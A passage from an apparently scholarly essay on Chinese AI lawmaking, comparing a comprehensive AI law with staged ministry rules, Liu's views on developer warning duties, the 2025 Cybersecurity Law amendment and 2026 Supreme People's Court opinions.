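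Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter of the Scholars' Draft, takes a middle course in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), proposing a law that promotes development, sets out general provisions and leaves the system to be completed in stages. This would give ministries a legal basis without fixing every detail. But it would do little for Liu's problem if the general provisions only required the parties to cooperate. Liu's scheme depends on details such as who must warn whom and who leads an assessment, and a well-written ministry rule could provide them sooner than a vague statute.

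Liu has not clearly taken a side between a comprehensive AI law and a set of coordinated measures. The 2025 article criticises rules that concentrate on one link in the chain, but either approach could meet that criticism. If Liu contributed to version 3.0, that would suggest some sympathy for a single law, though a scholar can help write a model text without thinking its adoption urgent. In the work on cross-border data flows, Liu preferred a separate instrument for each kind of risk, but that argument concerned trade negotiations.

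Lawmaking has so far followed the gradual approach. Despite the legislature's work plans, there was still no official draft of an AI law in early December 2026. The AI article that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 also covers ethics standards and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). The article mostly sets out what the state will support and strengthen, which gives regulators a basis for later rules.

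The Supreme People's Court also issued opinions on AI disputes in September 2026. Such opinions guide judges in applying existing law, which can help decide who pays after an accident. But they are a poor substitute for requiring developers to warn other firms before another accident occurs.
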